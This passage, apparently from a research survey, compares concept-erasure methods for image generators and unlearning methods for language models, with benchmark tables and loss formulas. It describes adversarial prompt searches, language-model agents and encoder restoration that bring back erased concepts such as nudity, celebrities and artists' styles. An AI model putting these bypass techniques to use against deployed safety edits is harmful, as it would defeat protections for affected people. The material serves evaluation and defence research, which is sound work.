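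Adjectives caused failures even when the prompt contained the erased object's name. Saha and colleagues erased single objects, which had appeared in 92 per cent of pictures before erasure. Afterwards, the object still appeared in 23 per cent of pictures with RECE and in about a third with ESD and SPM. The rate rose as the prompt moved further from the bare name. With all six methods, a model could have "bird" erased and still draw a red bird when prompted for one. Putting "red" before "bird" probably changes the vectors for "bird", so the edit works less well on them.

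Four judges agreed to within three points on each of these averages, so one judge's mistakes are less likely to explain them. But MACE's rate of 26 to 29 per cent here is far above the 2 per cent that Wei and colleagues found with fused names like "cutecat". Both kinds of prompt add to the name, so small differences in wording seem to matter a lot.

Erasing one object also affected others in the picture. When Saha and colleagues erased "couch" and asked for a blue couch and a potted plant, the plant could turn blue. Measured with CLIP, the unerased object took on the other object's adjective in 35 per cent of pictures before the edits and in 52 to 61 per cent after them. This attribute leakage shows that the rest of the prompt still affects the picture after the name has lost its effect, although it doesn't bring the couch back. Prompts that describe an erased object instead of naming it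 also rely on this remaining influence.

One remedy is to erase the object together with all 63 phrasings that add adjectives to its name. When Saha and colleagues did this in a single edit, the models still drew couches and shapes like teddy bears. Erasing the phrasings one after another worked much better. No model drew a teddy bear any more, although RECE and MACE still produced something like a couch. However, the list doesn't include descriptions that avoid the word "couch".

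### Related concepts and described styles

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) used EraseBench to request each target by name, then by equivalents that should disappear with it, and finally to request similar concepts that should survive. For "cat", the equivalents include "tabby" and the similar concepts include tigers and lynxes. For an artist, the equivalent is a description of the style without the name. Receler, one of the erasure methods tested, adds small "eraser" layers to the network and trains them with adversarial prompts. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which CLIP detected the requested concept.

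| Model | Object by name | Equivalents | Similar objects | Artist by name | Described style | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 80.7 | 69.0 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 61.9 | 40.3 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 52.2 | 61.0 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 36.7 | 49.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 37.4 | 27.4 |
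| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

Every method erased concepts less well when prompts used equivalents instead of names, and all of them damaged similar concepts. Receler was the best at erasing artists' names but damaged similar artists the most. UCE damaged them the least but often failed to erase the target. UCE may look weaker in Amara and colleagues' tests because they redirected its targets to an empty prompt, whereas Wei and colleagues used a broader class such as "animal".

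The figures for described styles conflict with EMMA's. With the same unedited generator, Amara and colleagues found the style in 81 per cent of pictures and Wei and colleagues in 11 to 19 per cent. The two groups used different descriptions, and Amara and colleagues detected the style with CLIP, while Wei and colleagues used a classifier trained on 129 classes of art style. The gap exists before any edit, so a claim that a certain share of styles "comes back" means little unless it states how the style was detected and how often it appeared before the edit.

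In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) present a benchmark called EraseEval, in which a language model proposes prompts that hint at the target without naming it. To avoid low starting rates, they look for prompts that make the unedited generator draw the target. They tested 11 methods on 18 targets. A picture scores zero if it still shows the target. Otherwise, its score is its similarity to the unedited model's picture, so a high score means the target is gone and little else has changed.

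For artists' styles, ESD averaged 0.18 on these indirect prompts, MACE 0.29, UCE 0.33 and Receler 0.42. Only SDD scored higher, at 0.58, but it ruined the model's other pictures. All 11 methods scored at least 0.93 when the prompt named the artist. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because named prompts were scored by comparing captions of the pictures, and indirect prompts by comparing the pictures themselves. Removing a style should also change a picture somewhat even when the edit works. Even so, an average of 0.18 suggests that many of the individual scores were zero, though the average doesn't show how many. Indirect scores were higher for celebrities (0.48 to 0.75) and for characters and logos (0.43 to 0.69), with objects in between (0.28 to 0.66).

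EMMA estimates how often a description gets a user the target, which is the figure a developer worried about ordinary use needs. Someone who wants to know whether the style is gone needs EraseEval's figure, which is closer to measuring whether descriptions that used to work still do.

Fuchi and Takagi also found that the choice of target can make a method look more effective than it is. Many methods struggled to erase cats, dogs and frogs even when prompts named them, but all did well on golf balls, gas pumps and tench, a kind of fish. The last three come from a small image collection that developers often use to test their methods.

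### What counts as a dog

Whether some of these results count as failures depends on whether the target, meaning everything the edit should remove, includes the subclass or the described look. Suppose an edited model receives ten prompts for "dog", ten for breeds such as "beagle", and ten for wolves and foxes, and draws the requested animal 0, 8 and 9 times respectively. If breeds belong to the target, the edit failed on 8 of 20 prompts and preserved 9 of 10 neighbours. If they do not, the same pictures mean it never failed and preserved 17 of 20.

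The benchmarks differ in how they decide which related concepts should be erased along with the target. Saha and colleagues put a concept and everything below it in the hierarchy into the "erase set" and all other concepts into the "preserve set". Amara and colleagues count a beagle as a dog when they erase "dog", but require the model to still generate golden retrievers when they erase "cocker spaniel". Xue and colleagues have a language model list 15 equivalents and 15 neighbours for each target and rate how certain each one is on a five-step scale. When "cat" is erased, for example, "Siamese cat" should be erased too, while "dog" should be kept. The scale allows for a fuzzy boundary between the two groups, but the language model largely decides where that boundary lies.

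Distances between text vectors cannot determine which concepts should be erased along with "dog". Xue and colleagues measured a distance of 0.42 from "dog" to "cat" in CLIP's text space and 0.54 from "dog" to "guide dog", so a method that erased everything within a fixed distance of "dog" could not remove guide dogs without also removing cats. When they erased objects with ESD, the object appeared in 3 per cent of pictures prompted with its name and 40 per cent of pictures prompted with equivalents.

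The developer's reply is weak for "vehicle". A car is a vehicle in ordinary usage, and it's hard to think of a reason to erase vehicles but keep cars. ESD's stated aim also concerns what the picture shows, whatever the prompt. The reply is much stronger for some of SEE's other classes. In one photograph collection, the label "outdoor" covers objects such as benches and fire hydrants, and few people who erased "outdoor" would expect fire hydrants to disappear too.

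Styles are the hardest case. One of Amara and colleagues' prompts for Van Gogh describes a field of sunflowers in a Post-Impressionist manner with swirling brushstrokes. Cézanne and Émile Bernard were also Post-Impressionists, and both are on the list of artists whose styles the edit must preserve. A picture that matches the description might therefore imitate Van Gogh or might only be Post-Impressionist. Fuchi and Takagi count it as a failure when a prompt about a starry night brings back Van Gogh's style, whereas Kumari and colleagues erased the title of his painting The Starry Night as a separate target. Either choice is defensible, but developers who choose after seeing the pictures can make almost any edit look successful.

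The target is probably best defined by what a picture shows rather than by the words that produce it. Then any prompt that produces a dog, including one about a wagging tail, counts as a failure to erase dogs, and only borderline pictures are open to dispute. Copyright holders could set the scope at different levels. *DyME* (2025) distinguishes a character (Mickey Mouse), a series and a whole brand (Disney), and reports that more of the individual characters still appear in generated images as the scope widens.

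Widening the scope of an erasure makes it harder to preserve related concepts. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" with tigers and panthers set to be preserved, pictures of related animals improved, but cats gradually returned. Narrow targets have the same problem. In *EraseBench* (2025), the first version of their paper, UCE kept 88 per cent of the concepts related to targets such as "cocker spaniel" recognisable, but the named target still appeared in 51 per cent of pictures. Receler cut this to 4 per cent but kept only 37 per cent of the related concepts recognisable. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that redirecting a concept to a closely related one protects other concepts best, while redirecting it to a synonym erases it least.

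### Older and newer generators

Nearly all of this evidence comes from old generators. Amara and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4, as did Fuchi and Takagi. Wei and colleagues also used it for every method except Forget-Me-Not, which they tested on version 2.1. Saha and colleagues report similar results on versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) adds translated names for 33 targets, and none of the methods tested was best on all of its criteria.

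*Erased, But Not Forgotten* (October 2025) noted that no systematic benchmark of robust erasure existed for FLUX. Part of the obstacle is getting existing methods to work on such models. *GEM* (2026) leaves Receler and other popular methods out of its comparison because they, or their available code, did not work on FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.

Later tests on newer generators are narrower. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) tests the removal of objects and styles on FLUX as well as on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. *SHIFT* (2026) tests the removal of Snoopy with 80 fixed prompts and checks whether the generator can still draw Mickey, Pikachu and ordinary dogs. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) tests Stable Diffusion 3 with 200 prompts per target, but keeps only prompts for which version 1.4 drew the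 target five times out of five. These prompts reliably produce the target in version 1.4 before erasure, but may not in Stable Diffusion 3.

*EraseAnything++* (2026) comes closest to testing indirect prompts on the newer designs. It reports that its edit prevents synonyms from bringing back an erased target. No study on EMMA's scale seems to have tried long descriptions on FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3. If these models follow descriptions more faithfully than Stable Diffusion 1.4 does, they will produce the described target more often before editing, and descriptions of celebrities could become a meaningful test of erasure.

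## Machine-found prompts and edits designed to resist them

People or language models wrote most of the prompts in the tests above, usually without seeing how the edited generator would respond. Automated searches for adversarial prompts, often called automated red-teaming, score each candidate by the generator's response and use that score to choose the next, so they can find prompts that nobody would think of writing.

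### Three searches that became standard tests

Papers on image defences mostly report results against three searches from 2024: Prompting4Debugging, UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compares all three on a model from which ESD had erased nudity. With ordinary prompts, 14 per cent of the model's pictures still showed nudity. Prompting4Debugging and UnlearnDiffAtk, which both need white-box access, raised this to 75 and 80 per cent. Ring-A-Bell, which needs only black-box access, raised it to 26 per cent.

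*M-ErasureBench* (2025) reports the same weakness. Adversarial prompts raised the rate at which erased targets reappeared from 27 to 67 per cent after ESD and from 19 to 37 per cent after UCE, while the rate after Receler stayed at 15 per cent. The unedited model drew the target about 95 per cent of the time with both ordinary and adversarial prompts, so the adversarial prompts were not simply clearer requests.

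### Training against the search

Receler uses adversarial training, which makes the search part of the edit. In outline, the developer solves a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\Big[\max_{c'}\,R(\theta,c')+\beta\,D(\theta)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $c'$ for an input. $R$ measures how strongly that input brings back the target, $D$ measures the damage to everything else, and $\beta$ sets how much the damage counts. The inner step keeps the weights fixed and searches for the input that brings back the target most strongly. The outer step changes the weights so that this input stops working, and then the inner step runs again on the changed model.

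The inner step usually searches over embeddings, the vectors that represent words, because a program can adjust a vector gradually but can only swap one word for another. If the search always found the worst possible input, a low final value of $R$ would guarantee a low value for every prompt. Real searches are short and can miss that input, so the edit may only protect against inputs similar to those the search found.

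The main methods differ in what the outer step changes. RACE retrains the image network, Receler trains its added eraser layers, and AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder. RECE, which needs no training, finds embeddings that revive the target and erases them with a direct calculation like UCE's.

Much of the computation happens in the inner step. To score an input accurately, the program has to average its effect over many noise levels and random noise patterns, and repeat this after every adjustment. AdvUnlearn saves time by drawing one new sample per adjustment, and RACE by using a single sample throughout. To measure how much such shortcuts weaken the search, Yin and colleagues ran a ten-step search on three partly erased models with 100 samples, 10 and one. CLIP's average score for how well the resulting pictures matched the target fell from 26.2 to 25.0 and then 23.8.

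Their own method, S-GRACE, keeps the single sample but penalises embeddings whose meaning drifts away from the target, which raised the score to 24.7. The outer step then retrains the text encoder to minimise

$$\big[1+\text{sim}(\tau(c),\tau_\theta(c'))\big]+\alpha\big[1-\text{sim}(\tau(c'),\tau_\theta(c'))\big]+\beta\,\lVert\tau(a)-\tau_\theta(a)\rVert^2$$

where $\tau$ is the original encoder, $\tau_\theta$ the edited one, $c$ the target, $c'$ an embedding from the inner step and $a$ a word to preserve. "Sim" is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The first term pushes the revived input away from the target. The second keeps it fairly close to its old meaning, so that the model draws something related instead of something arbitrary. The third holds the preserved words in place. Four rounds of both steps take about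 four minutes.

### Aligning the text encoder and removing directions

In TEA, Farashah and colleagues train the text encoder to fool a classifier, without searching for attacks. For explicit content, a language model wrote 50 prompts containing the target and five harmless counterparts for each. A second loss keeps the vectors of the harmless prompts close to their original values, and training takes five seconds.

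The argument is weakest where it links this training to the bound on concept risk described earlier. For the bound to hold, its last term must cover classifiers that can predict, from a text vector, how likely the image network is to draw the target. These classifiers may be much more complex than the one TEA trains against, so fooling that one does not guarantee that the term is small. Farashah and colleagues tested new linear classifiers and found the two kinds of prompt harder to separate at every layer of the encoder. This is evidence of alignment, but it does not measure the term in the bound.

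PARSE takes a third route. Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, first sort the text encoder's whole vocabulary. A word goes on the erase list if it steers the denoising in much the same direction as the target and if pictures made from it show the target. All other words go on the retain list. Each list gives a set of directions, $E_0$ and $R$, in the space of the cross-attention values. PARSE then multiplies the values by

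$$P=I-EE^{\top},\qquad E=\text{orth}\big((I-RR^{\top})E_0\big)$$

where $R$ has perpendicular columns of length one and "orth" gives the same form to $E$. The second formula takes out of the erase directions whatever they share with the retained ones, and the first removes what is left.

In the earlier three-axis example, UCE changed only what the name "dog" leads to. PARSE removes the dog feature's own direction, $(1,0)$, so the feature disappears whichever words produced it. But suppose "fox" is on the retain list and leads to an equal mixture of the dog feature and the general animal feature. The projection must then leave that mixture unchanged, so half of the dog feature remains. The real retain list has about 40,000 words, far more than the space has dimensions, so PARSE presumably keeps only their main directions, since keeping all of them would leave nothing to erase.

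PARSE then searches for embeddings that still produce the target concept. It removes the part of each embedding's direction that overlaps with what the model should retain, and adds the rest to the erase list unless too little is left. Indexing the vocabulary takes about five hours on several large processors but only has to be done once. Each edit then takes about eleven minutes on one processor.

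### What resistance costs

The table gives Yin and colleagues' results for nudity, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Apart from the last column, the figures are attack success rates in per cent. The test starts from 142 ordinary prompts with one picture each, so a difference of a few points can come from a handful of pictures. Some figures for other methods come from earlier papers that used the same settings.

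| Method | Ordinary prompts | Prompting4Debugging | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 14.1 |
| ESD | 14.0 | 75.0 | 26.1 | 80.0 | 14.4 |
| RECE | 15.5 | 64.8 | 13.4 | 65.5 | 14.5 |
| RACE | 5.0 | 49.0 | 19.7 | 47.0 | 16.1 |
| Receler | 26.8 | 31.2 | 1.1 | 42.3 | 14.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.8 | 19.7 | 16.9 | 21.1 | 15.0 |
| S-GRACE | 2.1 | 14.8 | 5.6 | 12.7 | 15.0 |

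FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, is the usual measure of image quality. A trained image network turns every picture into a list of features. The calculation then compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those features in a reference set ($r$) and in the generated pictures ($g$):

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

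A lower FID is better, and identical sets of pictures score zero. The unedited model scores 14 because its pictures differ from real photographs. Some papers use the unedited model's pictures as the reference instead, so FIDs from different papers are often not comparable.

AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE gain a lot of resistance while worsening FID by about one point. But FID is computed here on pictures generated from everyday captions, so it barely measures damage to concepts closely related to the target. Saha and colleagues found that several methods for erasing "garbage truck" also left the model unable to draw a tow truck, which would hardly affect the FID.

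A low attack success rate can also mislead, because attacks fail on a broken model. When Yin and colleagues dropped either of the last two terms from S-GRACE's outer step, UnlearnDiffAtk never succeeded, but the FID rose to about 90 and the model no longer drew coherent pictures. Broad concepts were much harder to keep erased. Against the full method, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in at most 4 per cent of attempts for artists' styles and objects, but in 38 per cent for violence and in 73 per cent for illegal activity.

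Researchers who had not proposed the methods also found that greater resistance often comes with lower image quality. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared 13 ways of erasing nudity, violence and horror. On Ring-A-Bell prompts, AdvUnlearn removed 94 per cent of the unsafe pictures, UCE 46 per cent and the stronger version of ESD 24 per cent. MACE removed 85 per cent without adversarial training, but its FID was the worst of all. Raising Safe Latent Diffusion from its medium to its maximum setting increased the share removed from 32 to 96 per cent but worsened the FID from 24 to 33.

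Receler is the only adversarially trained method in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*. Given 1,000 Ring-A-Bell prompts for each of 33 targets, it drew the target in 11 per cent of its pictures, the lowest rate of the seven methods, compared with 49 per cent for the unedited model. But it was also the worst at drawing the rest of a prompt that contained the target. After it erased Pikachu, one of ten pictures prompted with "banana" showed a banana, down from eight of ten before.

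However, an edit that resists attacks better than an older one can also do less damage to related concepts, especially if the older one was crude. In the same benchmark, ESD was less resistant than Receler and did more damage to related concepts. Shi, Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, erased two kinds of flower and two dog breeds, one at a time. In all four cases, RECE preserved the neighbouring kinds better than UCE (61 to 73 per cent accuracy, against 49 to 62) and erased the target at least as well.

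Some of the most resistant methods still impair a model's handling of other concepts. STEREO, another adversarially trained method, kept only about 52 per cent accuracy on unrelated concepts in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026), against 81 per cent for that paper's own method. *AEGIS* (2026) describes robust erasure without loss of other concepts as an unsolved problem. PARSE may come closest to solving it, though the evidence so far comes from its designers. In Saha and colleagues' tests, it matched STEREO's 5.4 per cent under UnlearnDiffAtk for nudity and left the FID almost unchanged.

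### Old prompt lists and fresh searches

The same attack can be a harder or easier test depending on how it is run. For their main comparison, Farashah and colleagues ran published lists of adversarial prompts on the edited models. AdvUnlearn let through 1 per cent of the Prompting4Debugging list, whereas Yin and colleagues report 20 per cent for the same method and attack. The results most likely differ because Yin and colleagues searched for prompts against the edited model itself, although the two groups also set the nudity detector to different thresholds.

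Attack success rates differ widely between papers even when the prompts come from fresh searches. Using UnlearnDiffAtk, Yin and colleagues report 21 per cent for AdvUnlearn and 31 per cent for STEREO, while Saha and colleagues report about 5 per cent for both. The gap between PARSE's 5 per cent and S-GRACE's 13 per cent therefore does not show that PARSE resists attacks better.

Old prompt lists also work less well on new generators. The lists that Farashah and colleagues used produced explicit content in 93 per cent of attempts on the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, but in only 43 per cent on the unedited version 3.5. TEA cut these rates to 1.1 and 7.5 per cent, or about 1 and 18 per cent of their original levels. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) describes a similar problem on SDXL-Turbo, another newer generator, where UCE did poorly with ordinary prompts but was among the best methods under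 UnlearnDiffAtk. The paper attributes this result to attack prompts that transfer badly between models.

Farashah and colleagues also ran searches with white-box access, and TEA had the lowest success rates of the methods they compared. Results for GLoCE, which adds small switchable modules to the image network, show why such tests matter. GLoCE let through only 3 per cent on the fixed lists for explicit content. But when the target was a celebrity and UnlearnDiffAtk had white-box access, the attack succeeded in 38 per cent of attempts against GLoCE and 4 per cent against TEA.

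A tester who knows how a defence works can do more than rerun a general search. TEA, AdvUnlearn and S-GRACE change only the text encoder, so someone who has the weights could restore the original encoder without searching for a prompt. *TINA* (2026) makes the related criticism that most defences guard the route from text to image but leave the visual knowledge in place. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that S-GRACE remains vulnerable to learned embeddings. PARSE does well against them, but its training uses the same kind of search, so this is not an independent test.

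In *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents that adapt their tests to each edited model by revising them based on the results. They used ESD to erase ten targets from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and generated 100 pictures per target with each kind of test. The agents brought the target back in 51 per cent of pictures on average. Ring-A-Bell's ten results average 49 per cent, although the paper's table gives 46. Adaptation made the biggest difference where the other tests found almost nothing. The agents brought back Mickey Mouse in 20 per cent of pictures and Superman in 17 per cent, compared with 1 and 2 per cent for Ring-A-Bell. On violence, the agents did worse than Ring-A-Bell, with 20 per cent compared with 54 per cent.

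The agents also found at least one failure for nearly every combination of target and editing method, including UCE and MACE. The only exception was Superman after MACE. But the study did not include AdvUnlearn, RACE or Receler, so it does not show how well adversarially trained edits withstand a tester that adapts.

### From machine-found prompts to plain descriptions

Edits that resist machine-found prompts only partly resist plain descriptions. In Amara and colleagues' tests, AdvUnlearn and Receler withstood indirect prompts better than ESD, but a described style still came back in 37 and 45 per cent of pictures. When Yin and colleagues tested Van Gogh's style, the machine-found prompts of UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 2 per cent of attempts against AdvUnlearn and never against Receler. The gap is large, although the two groups used different judges and it is debatable whether a described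 style should count as a target.

A likely reason is that the inner step searches close to the target's name. S-GRACE starts each search from the name with a random prefix, and its penalty keeps the embedding close to the target in meaning. A sentence about a loyal companion with a wagging tail could lie well outside the searched region and still produce an image of a dog.

Chen and colleagues similarly found that AdvUnlearn removed 94 per cent of unsafe pictures on Ring-A-Bell prompts but only 71 per cent on four collections of ordinary prompts. They trained it somewhat differently for the two tests, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, many of the ordinary prompts were not openly offensive, and a prompt's offensiveness was a poor predictor of whether its picture was unsafe.

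Prompts written by a language model can also defeat adversarially trained edits. In *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge* (2025), such prompts recovered erased concepts after both ESD and Receler. After Van Gogh's style was erased, CLIP detected it 60 to 80 percentage points more often with some of these prompts than with a prompt that simply named the style.

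Whether readable or machine-found prompts are the harder test depends on the erased concept. Xue and colleagues tested both kinds on the same ESD models. Readable prompts brought back airplanes in 94 per cent of pictures, compared with 76 per cent for Ring-A-Bell prompts. For nudity, the figures were 38 per cent for readable prompts and 84 per cent for Ring-A-Bell. A developer who used only the readable prompts would have greatly underestimated how much nudity the model could still produce.

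## How language models are trained to forget

Most unlearning methods, like most methods of concept erasure, train a finished model further, using a forget set and usually a retain set. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write the general problem as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

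where $x$ is a question, $y$ its answer, $\theta$ the model's weights and $\lambda$ the importance of the retain set. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is usually the ordinary training loss, so the model keeps practising what it should still know. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss $\ell_f$.

### Gradient ascent and its collapse

Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to the answer. Ordinary training minimises $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which makes the answer more probable. Gradient ascent flips the sign and minimises

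$$\ell_f=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

in the hope of undoing what the model learned from the forget set.

This loss has no minimum, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) also shows, with a simple classifier, that the push on an answer stays about equally strong after the model has stopped giving it. The model therefore keeps moving away from its starting point and soon answers everything with gibberish, which the paper calls catastrophic collapse. Stopping early helps only if the developer knows when to stop. In the paper's smallest test, the best time to stop was after six training steps, and the researchers found no pattern that would predict it for other cases.

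Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey of unlearning methods, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, that gradient ascent takes a new path rather than retracing the original training, which leaves the model's internal representations largely intact.

### NPO slows down as the answer disappears

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, adapts a method that developers use to teach models which answers people prefer. That method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues treat each answer in the forget set as a rejected one and leave out the preferred one. Let $r$ be the answer's new probability divided by its probability before unlearning. The loss is then

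$$\ell_f=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+r^{\beta}\big),\qquad r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a setting that the developer chooses. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

$$w=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the weight changes as follows.

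| $r$ | $r^{0.1}$ | NPO's weight | Gradient ascent's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change yet) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| one hundredth | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1 |
| one hundred-thousandth | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1 |
| one ten-billionth | 0.1 | 0.18 | 1 |

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a 20-token answer falls to about one ten-billionth of its original probability when each token falls to about a third. By then, the weight on NPO's gradient is less than a fifth of its original value. A larger $\beta$ slows the training much sooner. With $\beta=1$, the weight is already 0.18 when $r$ is one tenth. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

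Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that, in a simple model, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. The drawback is that NPO removes the targeted data less strongly than gradient ascent does, as *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) finds.

### SimNPO and AltPO

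NPO's brake has no effect at first, because $r$ is 1 for every answer before the first step. Every answer therefore gets the full weight, and the training behaves like gradient ascent. Fan, Liu and colleagues also object to measuring progress against the old model. NPO has to lower an answer's probability by the same factor whether the old model gave it a low or a high probability. This wastes training on the unlikely answers and may leave too little for the likely ones. In their test, NPO made the model forget the longer half of the answers better than the shorter half.

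Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the old model from the forget loss and adjusts for the length of the answer, $|y|$:

$$\ell_f=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is an optional margin that is normally zero. If $\bar p$ is the average probability of the answer's tokens (their geometric mean), the weight on the gradient becomes

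$$w'=\frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+\bar p^{\,\beta}}$$

This weight is at most 0.2 for an answer of five tokens and 0.05 for one of 20, so training emphasizes short answers from the start. But the forget loss no longer contains anything that keeps the model close to the original. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that models trained with SimNPO often drift far from the original and lose much of their general ability, even with a retain loss. Fan, Liu and colleagues found SimNPO slightly better than NPO at preserving ability, so the result seems to depend on the task and the settings.

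Making an answer improbable does not determine what the model should say instead. Some methods teach it to say "I don't know". AltPO, short for alternate preference optimization, instead rewards plausible alternative answers while it penalises the original, as Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* In effect it puts the preferred answer back into DPO. With $r_f$ for the forget answer and $r_a$ for the alternative, each again a new probability divided by an old one, a loss of this kind is

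$$\ell=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(\beta\log r_a-\beta\log r_f\big)$$

and the weight on its gradient is $2r_f^{\beta}/(r_f^{\beta}+r_a^{\beta})$. Setting $r_a=1$ gives NPO's weight. If the alternative becomes more probable, the training slows down sooner, so it need not drive the original answer to such an extreme.

A model that never learned the fact would probably guess, and AltPO trains the model to imitate such guesses. The user then gets a confident but false answer, and a developer may prefer a refusal.

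### RMU scrambles the activations

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, doesn't train on answers at all. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, designed it to remove a whole field of hazardous knowledge. It works on activations, the numbers that a layer of the model computes for each token. Let $M_\theta(t)$ be the activations for token $t$ at one chosen layer, and $M_0(t)$ those of a frozen copy of the original model. RMU minimises

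$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert M_\theta(t)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert M_\theta(t)-M_0(t)\rVert^2$$

where both averages run over the tokens of the texts. The vector $u$ points in a random direction that stays the same throughout the training, $c$ sets how far to push, and $\alpha$ is the importance of the retain texts. Every token of every forget text moves towards the same point, whatever the text is about, while the activations on retain texts stay where they were. Li and colleagues found that enlarging the activations in the earlier layers makes it hard for later layers to process them. The training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

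Li and colleagues collected biology and computing texts to use as retain texts, but RMU worked better with general Wikipedia articles, because training on texts close to the forbidden subject could teach the model that subject again. As a result, RMU has little information for distinguishing hazardous virology from ordinary virology. In their tests, it largely preserved scores on college biology but greatly reduced scores on introductory virology and computer security.

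### One wording of a fact

Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and AltPO all lower the probability of particular strings, such as "Charles Darwin" as the answer to "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" The loss contains no term for the fact itself, so the probability of another wording changes only because it depends on some of the same weights. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) similarly describes SimNPO as suppressing target responses at the sequence level.

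How far the effect spreads depends on the overlap between gradients. Let $g$ be the gradient of the log probability of the trained answer, and $g'$ the gradient for the answer to a different question. After a small step against $g$, the ratio of the two changes is approximately

$$\frac{\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')}{\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\approx\frac{g'\cdot g}{\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that this ratio stays constant during training and that the model initially gave "Charles Darwin" a probability of 0.9 when asked whose name is on the title page. Training then cuts the probability of the answer to the original question to one ten-billionth of its initial value. With a ratio of 0.3, the probability of the title-page answer falls to 0.0009. With a ratio of 0.05, it falls only to 0.28, so the model will still often answer correctly. By this point, NPO's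 weight on the trained question has fallen to 0.18, which slows further training. That weight is calculated from the probability of the string in the forget set, regardless of how well the model still answers the title-page question.

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, measured such an effect with facts about famous people. Gradient ascent on ordinary text reduced the probability of the correct answer by 49 per cent in fill-in-the-blank questions but by only 20 per cent in multiple-choice questions. To fill in a blank about Stephen King's birth, the model has to produce "1947", which the training had suppressed, whereas a multiple-choice question only requires a letter such as "A". Guessing explains some of the gap, since a model that knows nothing still gives the correct letter a probability of about 25 per cent. But if the probability was 80 per cent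 before unlearning, a drop to 25 per cent would be a reduction of 69 per cent, far more than the 20 per cent measured.

RMU is less tied to particular answers. Li and colleagues applied it using research papers and program files, without the test questions. Scores on multiple-choice questions still fell, so the effect carried over to a format that was not in the forget set. It may not carry over to every format, because a question phrased very differently may produce activations that the training never changed.

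### Unlearning through the prompt

Some methods leave the weights unchanged and add something to the input. In-context unlearning puts worked examples before the user's question. In Gupta and colleagues' implementation, these include correct answers to questions from the retain set and an incorrect answer to the question the model should no longer be able to answer. The model then tends to continue the pattern. This works only if the forbidden question appears in the prompt, and the model's context window limits the number of examples.

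Soft prompts replace the readable examples with a few trained vectors, and the program adds the same vectors to every question. During training, one part of the loss discourages answers from the forget set, and another keeps predictions on the retain set close to the original ones.

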